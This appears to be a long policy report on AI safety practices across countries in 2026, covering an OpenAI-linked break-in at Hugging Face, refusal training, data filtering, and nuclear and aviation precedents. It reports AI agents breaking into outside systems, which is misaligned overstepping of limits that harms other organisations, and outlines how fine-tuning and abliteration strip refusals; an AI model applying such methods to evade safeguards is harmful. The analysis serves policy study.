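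Hugging Face's own AI monitoring detected the attack. To work out what the attacker had done from more than 17,000 logged events, its staff had to give a model the attacker's commands and code. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker submitting the same malicious code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, running on the company's own machines, and finished in hours a job that usually takes days.

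At that point neither company knew who was behind the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how they found out. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the same day without realising that its own models were responsible. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

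#### What people concluded from it

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that a company under attack cannot have tools that flag its account or refuse to examine malicious code (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue's business depends on open models, so he gains if defenders turn to them.

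His company's report is more measured. It states that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and recommends that defenders have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an emergency. Running GLM-5.2 internally also kept the stolen credentials and attack data inside the company. That advantage would remain even if American filters could recognise an investigator, so better filters might not bring all of this work back to American models.

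Sacks's conclusion goes too far. GLM-5.2 handles attack tasks as well as defensive ones without issue, and a filter that let any investigator submit malicious code would also let in anyone who claimed to be one. OpenAI avoids this problem in its programme for approved defenders by checking who the customer is. But such programmes help only people who joined before they needed them, and Foerster told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access than those who study defence.

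Hugging Face is also an unusual customer. It employs experts in open models, owns the hardware to run a very large one and continued working with OpenAI afterwards. A regional hospital that relied on filtered American models and had no hardware of its own would probably have had no alternative. The episode shows that strict safeguards can push a capable organisation towards a Chinese model for one urgent job, but not how often this happens.

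### Refusal training

Refusal training stays with the model when someone downloads it. In July 2026 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, measured how much protection that gives. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and compared them with American models as the public uses them, filters included.

- On 30 openly malicious hacking requests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the time. It did so even when the testers used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks.
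- On 10 tasks that required the model to build a working attack on a software flaw, it never refused, although each task could run to 300 messages.
- On sensitive biology questions, it answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese ones.
- None of 31 published methods for hijacking an AI agent, for example through a booby-trapped email, worked on it. When CAISI generated new attacks automatically, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models and not as long as the American closed ones.

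GLM-5.2 refuses when a user announces a criminal purpose, but helps when the same work is presented as a technical task. Some of the gap between it and the American models comes from filters on American servers rather than better refusal training. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without filters, because someone running it at home would have none, and notes that Z.ai's own service might give different results.

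In a joint test of Kimi K3 two weeks later, British and American testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most that each model could do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore does not compare safeguards.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, a test using 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
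| Flaws that the model turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The American models attempted the work with their safeguards off, so the test does not show how much stricter their public versions are.

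#### Removing refusals

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact, and notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove them. This is usually done by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Each training step changes the model's weights slightly, based on one batch of examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps or fewer are consistently enough to undo existing protections, including those designed to resist fine-tuning. Earlier researchers suggested that this is because fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them.

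Another method, abliteration, requires no further training. Someone compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a pattern associated with refusing, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. Tech Against Terrorism, a group that helps technology companies counter terrorist use of their services, tested major open and closed models on terrorism-related requests. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, reports that the results were generally poor and that abliterated models had almost no guardrails left.

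Fine-tuning can also disable a model's protections by accident. O'Brien and colleagues trained some of their models with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon made this protection ineffective. A law firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own contracts could unintentionally weaken the developer's safeguards in the same way.

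### Knowledge the model never acquired

Filtering the training data, by contrast, is meant to leave no hidden ability to uncover. O'Brien's team, from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learnt from 550 billion tokens of text.

The filter had two stages. The first checked each training document against a list of terms that the researchers had drawn from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects relevant to biological weapons. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained few enough of these terms to pass. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which of the rest to remove. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had caught, about 8 per cent of the total.

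The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, when guessing should score 25, so they dropped every question that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version in which the model could not compare the answers, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than an unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking. Filtering had no noticeable effect on scores in other subjects.

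The team then attacked its own models in several ways.

| Attack | Filtered models | Models with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text | Learnt nothing dangerous | Protection soon failed |
| Fine-tuning on biology text relevant to weapons | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Failed more than ten times sooner |
| Questions accompanied by a passage containing the answer | Answered well | Resisted |
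| Fine-tuning and a passage together | Failed | Failed |

The second attack used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the models' original training text. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent. The researchers accept that this is not much, and that anyone who can run a hundred training steps could run several thousand more. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding the text. The harmless stand-in dataset and its questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous collection would require rarer expertise.

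The third attack matters more as models become agents that can search the web. A filtered model has not learnt the dangerous facts but can still use them if it finds them. The researchers point out that a person who can find a page containing those facts could often read it without a model's help. That argument is weaker for material only an expert could understand, because models are especially good at explaining difficult text.

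Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, such as how a particular virus mutates. A tendency to insult people or go along with bad requests doesn't depend on particular facts, so there is no small set of documents to remove. O'Brien's team also tried teaching models false biology, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

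The main uncertainty is scale. The models were small and could not hold a conversation, and the researchers stopped training them at a level well below other models of their size. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters. A larger model may be better able to use the remaining data to work out what the filter removed.

### Moonshot trims its own model

In October 2026 Moonshot applied a related idea to a model near the frontier. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. It removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, Moonshot wanted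 to cut the model's ability to find and exploit flaws without harming its general programming ability.

Moonshot says it took measures to reduce the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the released model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which alarmed Washington in July. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the predecessor scored 33 per cent, the released model 81 per cent, and a version without the measures 90.5 per cent. The measures therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement.

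Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology, because finding a flaw in software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it, whereas a model needs few facts about viruses to write a spreadsheet program. The filtering also came after the base model had learnt whatever it knew about hacking. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model shares its base with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in later training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the text before their models had learnt anything, so their results on resistance to fine-tuning don't carry over to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Someone with suitable practice tasks might be able to restore the missing skill.

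Moonshot also explained its limit, saying it did not want to publish open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. That limit moves whenever the strongest models improve, including closed ones. If American labs release models that are better at hacking next year, Moonshot can publish stronger weights and stay within its limit. The rule would prevent an open-weight model from being the world's best at hacking, but it would not keep any fixed level of hacking ability from criminals.

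Moonshot's motives are unclear. It may have been preparing for export controls that China had proposed a week before the release, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools that find flaws automatically. Either way, the Chinese developer had no closed service to rely on and built this safety measure into its weights, which somewhat reduced the model's performance.

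### Tests and promises inside the company

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results of its own on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, according to CAISI. In August it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published hacking scores and arranged for approved security companies to evaluate the model before the release.

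OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. Z.ai's restriction lasted two weeks, until anyone could download the weights. The delay gave the approved companies a short head start, a small version of Toner's adaptation buffer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded by warning about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art.

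#### What Chinese developers have promised

Chinese developers have signed general promises more readily than they have published risk thresholds. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was among the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The signatories agreed to publish, by the February 2025 Paris summit, the level of risk at which they would not develop or release a model. Zhipu and the French company Mistral both missed the deadline.

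In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a separate set of commitments that a Chinese industry association had drawn up. They promised to test their models for dangers before release and to be more open about what the models can do, but they did not name any ability that would oblige them to stop.

The nearest Chinese equivalent to an American company's threshold document is a framework published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI. Under the framework, crossing a "yellow line" calls for stronger protections and a restricted release, and crossing a "red line" means suspending development or release. Companies can use the framework as a template, but it does not bind them.

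Outsiders can check little of this. By Anthropic's count, 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published safety results in 2025, and the record has improved since then, at least on hacking. Z.ai and Moonshot both acted on hacking, which had been in the news all summer and which the Chinese government was preparing to regulate. Both gave less attention in their releases to biology, where the evidence for data filtering is strongest. According to Raschka, Moonshot published the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November, so outsiders can now test them, but the comparison with the version without the measures comes from Moonshot's own test.

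#### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Practices that depend on the company can also weaken in the leading country. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other companies modeled their thresholds on it. In the policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models' abilities outran its safety measures, regardless of what other companies did.

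In February 2026 Anthropic dropped it. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Amodei's September plan for companies to slow down together follows the same logic.

The argument has some force, since a pause by Anthropic alone would not have kept Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that competitors might not follow its policy, and the promise's value depended on Anthropic keeping it when that was inconvenient. If a rule binds a company only when its rivals accept it, each company has a reason to wait for the others.

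The change also fits the prediction that competition first erodes the practices that delay releases. Anthropic kept less burdensome practices, such as testing its models and publishing a long report with each major one, but gave up the one that could have delayed a release by months. Six months later Z.ai, a follower, introduced a two-week delay, a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause.

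## How safety practices have crossed borders

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its rivals might not follow. Governments have had the same worry about nuclear weapons, reactors and airliners, yet safety practices in all three fields have spread between countries that distrusted each other. Sometimes an experienced country taught a newcomer, but more often the practice came with a sale or spread only after people had died.

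### Locks for a rival's bombs

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code, so a thief or a mutinous officer can't use it. American laboratories developed the locks around 1960, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered the armed forces to fit them to American weapons in Europe.

The United States wanted the Soviet Union to put such locks on its nuclear weapons too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. In December 1962, less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis ended, John McNaughton, a senior Defense Department official, described the idea in a public speech in Michigan that he expected Soviet officials to notice.

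Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares four cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) to explain why the United States gave this kind of help to some countries and refused it to others.

| Possible recipient | Period | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Early 1960s | Shared the idea of the lock |
| China | 1990s | Held back the locks, although the two countries' weapons laboratories were in contact |
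| Pakistan | Around 1998 to 2003 | Held back the locks, but helped with simpler security measures |
| Russia | From 1994 | Helped protect warheads and nuclear material |

Ding's explanation depends on both the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two countries' scientists. In 1962 the lock was simple enough that Soviet engineers could learn the main idea from a speech and design their own. By the 1990s the locks were built so deeply into the weapons that explaining them risked revealing how American bombs worked. Much of this knowledge is also unwritten, so engineers learn it by working side by side.

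American and Russian weapons scientists had already worked together, visiting each other's test sites in 1988 to measure nuclear explosions. American and Chinese scientists began cooperating only in the 1990s, and their contacts collapsed in 1999 amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs. In Pakistan's case, the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help other countries make nuclear weapons, and Pakistani officials feared that an American lock would contain a hidden off switch.

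Four cases with the same donor cannot fully separate Ding's explanation from ordinary politics, because Washington was on better terms with Moscow than with Beijing in the 1990s. But politics alone does not explain Washington's openness in 1962, when its relations with Moscow were extremely poor.

To teach a rival about safety, a country must know more about it than the rival does. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that when the two countries began to cooperate after the early 1970s, the United States was pre-eminent and China was "eager to learn". The teaching country must also have something to fear from its rival's mistakes, but it doesn't need a large market.

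Some AI safety methods can be shared openly, like the nuclear weapon lock of 1962. O'Brien and colleagues described how to filter biology out of training data, and a Chinese lab can apply the method without meeting them. Tests for dangerous abilities are riskier to share, like the locks of the 1990s, because they can teach a rival too much, according to Sheehan. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the nuclear precedent and suggests that the two countries may be safer discussing risk management or incident reporting than giving each other technical help. It also argues that experts need to get to know each other before their governments need them to cooperate.

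Those relationships are getting harder to maintain. In 2016 China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing, but strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation there, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats. Experts from both countries still met there in July 2026, but they had no authority to commit their governments.

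### Conditions on a reactor

The United States also spread nuclear rules through trade. Before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel, the buyer's government has to sign a 123 agreement, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The State Department negotiates the agreement, and it takes effect unless Congress votes to stop it. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) counts 26 of these agreements, covering 50 countries.

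*A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*, a speech by the State Department official Christopher Ford published by New Paradigms Forum, lists what American law requires of countries that buy American nuclear technology. A buyer must use the technology peacefully, protect nuclear material from theft and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It also needs American consent to pass the material on, or to enrich or reprocess it, since both processes can yield material for a bomb.

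The IAEA's inspectors work much like auditors. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. The inspectors count and weigh it, put seals on containers, leave cameras running and check the results against the government's records. If material is missing and nobody can explain why, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council.

Nuclear inspections apply regardless of who built the reactor, and countries agreed to them after the American monopoly on the bomb had ended. In 1946, when no other country had the bomb, the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology but would have kept its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires most countries to accept inspections, followed in 1968, when both powers had thousands of weapons and neither wanted more countries to have them.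 That history supports Salib's argument that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

#### When American exports fell

If the conditions had depended on American sales, they should have weakened as those sales declined. Of the 33 reactors that foreign suppliers began building between 2000 and the early 2020s, American companies supplied four, while Russian and Chinese companies supplied 19. The last American-owned company that enriched uranium commercially stopped in 2013. American officials warned that Russia and China would win customers by setting weaker conditions.

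In November 2020, Adam Stulberg and Jonathan Darsey tested that warning for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbours. They scored 102 agreements, 58 Russian and 44 American, on how strictly each handled inspections, transfers of sensitive technology, enrichment and reprocessing, and resale to other countries.

American terms were stricter on average. Nearly a quarter of the Russian agreements scored in the bottom third, and some of the weakest were with Egypt, Iran and Syria. But Russia's terms became much stricter after 2010, when its exports were growing fastest. Russia went further than the United States in one area, by taking back spent fuel and banning transfers of weapons-related technology unless the two governments formally amended their agreement. Stulberg and Darsey found no systematic "race to the bottom".

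Stulberg and Darsey scored what governments signed, which may differ from what those governments enforce, and they do not claim to know why Russia tightened its terms. Russia had good reasons of its own to do so. After the Soviet Union helped China with nuclear technology in the 1950s, China built a bomb, and the Soviets sold few reactors abroad for about a decade while they reconsidered their policy.

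Countries that buy nuclear technology can still use competition between suppliers to resist conditions. Saudi Arabia refused an American demand to give up uranium enrichment and reprocessing, and hinted that it could buy from another supplier. China has announced at least 14 nuclear agreements since 2010 without publishing their texts, so outsiders cannot assess their terms.

Russia has also shown that an exporter can sign strict rules on one danger while creating another. In March 2022, after the Stulberg and Darsey study, its troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, after a battle that set a building on fire. Some customers left, including Finland, which cancelled a reactor that Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, was going to build. However, CSIS's *The Geopolitics of Russia’s Civil Nuclear Exports Four Years into the War* calls the war's overall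 effect on Russia's influence in the market mixed.

American market power was important in establishing the export conditions. The conditions outlasted that power because an international agency did the inspecting and because the country that took over the market also feared the spread of nuclear weapons. An AI developer would have a harder time attaching conditions to its model. A reactor's owner needs fuel, spare parts and expert help for decades, all of which the supplier can withhold, while someone who has downloaded an open-weight model needs nothing more from its developer.

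#### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By the end of September, with the Cold War still under way, dozens of governments, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, had signed a convention that requires a country to warn others of an accident whose fallout could cross its borders.

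In 1989, power companies founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members inspect one another's plants. In an interview with the research philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Ding says that such associations were responsible for much of the spread of nuclear and aviation safety practices. An accident at one plant frightens the public about all of them, so the best operators have reason to help the worst.

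These associations are secretive, and Ding thinks this helps them. A badly run plant will share its safety data if only other operators will see it, but not if the press will too. He accepts that public scrutiny works better in many other fields. AI companies have so far relied mainly on publishing model cards and risk reports. Their closest equivalent to the operators' association is the Frontier Model Forum, which four American companies founded in 2023. Chinese labs have less reason to join an American group than Soviet operators had to join an international one after Chernobyl.

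An association like this depends more on an accident than on a leader. Ding says severe loss of life has usually been the tipping point for new safety rules, and AI has not yet caused an accident on that scale. The break-in at Hugging Face led several governments and companies to act, but it killed nobody.

### Who certifies an airliner

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, a regulator has to certify the design. The regulator in the manufacturer's country does most of the review, and regulators elsewhere usually accept its judgement after their own checks. The United States had the largest aircraft industry for decades, so much of the world relied on its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

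The FAA could also pressure foreign regulators. Since 1992 it has checked whether they meet international standards, and airlines from countries that fail cannot open new routes to the United States. It downgraded India in January 2014 and restored its rating in April 2015.

China learnt from this system. Its airlines had a series of fatal crashes between 1990 and 2002 and a reputation as some of the most dangerous in the world. The Marron Institute, a research centre at New York University, credits the recovery to a rapid overhaul that copied good rules from elsewhere. Boeing, Airbus and the FAA pressed for reform. Boeing and Airbus wanted to sell aircraft in China, and Chinese airlines wanted to grow.

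China adapted the American approach to reporting aviation mistakes. American pilots and mechanics report mistakes freely because the system protects those who do. In China, people feared that they would be punished for reporting. According to Ding's interviews, regulators punished people more heavily for keeping quiet and ended up with an equally rigorous record of incidents. When the FAA later tried to help India improve aviation safety, it held up China as the model.

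#### March 2019

On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Investigators later found that software on both aircraft had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

| Date in 2019 | What regulators did |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China orders its airlines to stop flying the aircraft, of which they had nearly 100. The FAA tells airlines that it is airworthy. |
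| 12 March | The European Union, Britain, Australia and others ground it. The FAA says it has no basis to do so. |
| 13 March | Canada grounds it, and then the United States does, citing new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage. |

China's regulator may not have acted out of caution alone, because China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing an airliner to compete with Boeing's. The European Union, which grounded the aircraft a day later, is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor. But Australia, which makes no large airliners, grounded it the same day as the EU, and later evidence supported the decision.

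After the crashes, other regulators no longer automatically trusted the FAA. Officials from nine foreign aviation authorities, including China's, joined a review of how the FAA had certified the aircraft. They found that the agency had not properly understood the software, partly because Boeing's documents described it in fragments. The FAA had also let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. It cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. European regulators made their own assessment and cleared it in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

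Aviation safety needed an American lead to get started and a large market to give it force. The crashes of 2018 and 2019 showed other regulators that they could not rely on the United States alone. The system survived the American mistake because other countries had enough expertise to disagree. AI would need much the same expertise, since developers do most of the testing of their own models and only a few governments can check the results. Chatham House's advice that Britain should build up its ability to evaluate models, whoever makes them, follows the same logic.

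### The Brussels effect

A government can also spread its rules without making the product. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012, because the European Union does it more often than anyone else. A company that wants European customers has to follow EU rules, and it may decide that following them everywhere is cheaper than making two versions of its product.

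The EU passed a law requiring new phones to have a USB-C socket by the end of 2024. Apple, which had used its own connector since 2012, changed the iPhone worldwide in 2023. When another EU law forced it to allow rival app stores on the iPhone, however, Apple at first allowed them only in the EU. Making phones with two kinds of socket would have been expensive, but a software setting can differ between countries at little cost.

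Bradford sets out five conditions for the Brussels effect. The EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI models such as Claude and Kimi, meets some of them better than others.

| Condition | What it means | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Leaving would cost companies too much | About 450 million people, but Meta has withheld some models from the EU |
| Ability to enforce | Regulators have the staff and powers to punish | Broad powers since August 2026, hardly used so far |
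| Strict rules | The rules ask more than those elsewhere | Stricter than American federal law |
| Targets that can't move | Companies can't escape by relocating | The law applies to models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is |
| One version for all | Separate products would cost too much | True of training and testing, but not of filters and reports |

The last condition matters most for safety practices. A developer trains a large model once and tests its most dangerous abilities once, so an EU testing requirement also protects people in Brazil. But a developer can send incident reports only to Brussels, or switch on a filter only for European users. Sorting users by country is much easier than sorting them by nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June.

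#### Open-weight models

Under the AI Act, developers who publish an open-weight model under a free and open licence don't have to prepare most of the technical documents that other developers owe the authorities and their customers. They still have to respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

The relief ends when a model poses what the law calls systemic risk. The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the European Commission can designate smaller models. Developers of these models must test for and reduce serious dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Under the Commission's guidelines, the relief also excludes models whose licences restrict large commercial users, as Kimi K3's does.

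Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by inspecting models, ordering developers to withdraw them from the European market, and fining developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But if the Commission ordered Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3, European companies that had already downloaded it would keep their copies. A fine would still hurt a Chinese company that sold paid services in Europe, but not one that only gave its weights away.

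#### The code of practice

The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to show developers how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter asks them to decide in advance which levels of risk are unacceptable and to send the Commission a report on each model before release. American companies had invented most of these practices for their own frameworks, so the EU was helping to write American norms into law.

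The first list of signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. No Chinese developer was on the list. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the EU's AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

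The code therefore bound the companies that already followed similar practices and missed the ones whose models Europeans increasingly download. California passed a similar law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It is hard to tell how much the EU influenced California, since both were drawing on what the companies had already promised in Seoul.

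Enforcement has begun with American companies that develop closed models. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents broke into outside systems during tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests, because it exempts research on models before they reach the market. If they are right, the Commission may have no power over models at some of the times when they are most dangerous.

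The Brussels effect requires a large market but not a technological lead. No European company makes a model that competes with the best American or Chinese ones. The effect doesn't require an accident either, although one may prompt a regulator to use its powers. The effect is weakest where a product is free and the user keeps a copy.

### What rival states have agreed on AI

The United States and China have been moving slowly towards the kind of narrow agreement that followed Chernobyl. In May 2024 their officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva, with little result. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

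President Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September 2026. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November, and speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement gave few details.

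CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. But ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the meeting left competition over technology unresolved, which includes the chip controls that Amodei's plan depends on.

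An incident channel is modest, but it is close to what RAND suggested the year before, and it requires neither side to give anything up. Moscow and Washington set up their hotline in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis. The new channel similarly followed a summer in which American AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and both governments had worried about Chinese hacking models. The timing suggests fear played a part, although the summit was mostly about trade. The channel obliges neither country to test a model or hold one back. It also depends on a government knowing an incident has happened, and in July OpenAI took days to work out that its own models were responsible for the attack.

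#### The organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a China-led body based in Shanghai. It is meant to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders, and describes the body as an attempt to shape the rules outside the United Nations.

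Apart from China, none of the countries named in these reports has a company near the frontier, so the organisation has little influence for now on how developers train or test the strongest models. It may have more influence on how governments use AI. In his speech opening the Shanghai conference, Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. Officials who learn regulation in China may go home favouring what Chinese regulators do well, such as registering models and labelling AI-generated content.

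China is pursuing the same adoption strategy that some Americans recommend for the United States, with itself as the leader. Xi presented the organisation as an answer to calls from the Global South, and countries that use Chinese models and are excluded from American discussions have little to lose by joining.

#### Paris and the United Nations

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

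No leading country backed the Paris Call, and staying out carried no risk of market penalties. Companies that already invite outside testers gave up little by signing, and nothing happened to those that didn't sign. Any effect the Paris Call has will probably come from the shared warnings, which are useful to members even when others refuse to join.

Two weeks later, UN secretary-general António Guterres made the most ambitious proposal, calling on 23 November for a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He had also attended the signing in Shanghai and told the conference there the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

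A year is very little time to set up international inspections. President Eisenhower proposed an international nuclear agency in December 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957 with both superpowers as members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made its inspections nearly universal, took effect only in 1970. Governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, but it only required them to report accidents, and its negotiators had just seen the harm caused by a delay in reporting one.

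AI inspectors would also have trouble deciding what to count. Uranium is heavy, scarce and hard to enrich, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them onto a few hard drives. Training clusters are easier to find, as Toner points out, so a treaty could plausibly cover new training runs, but it could do little about models people have already downloaded.
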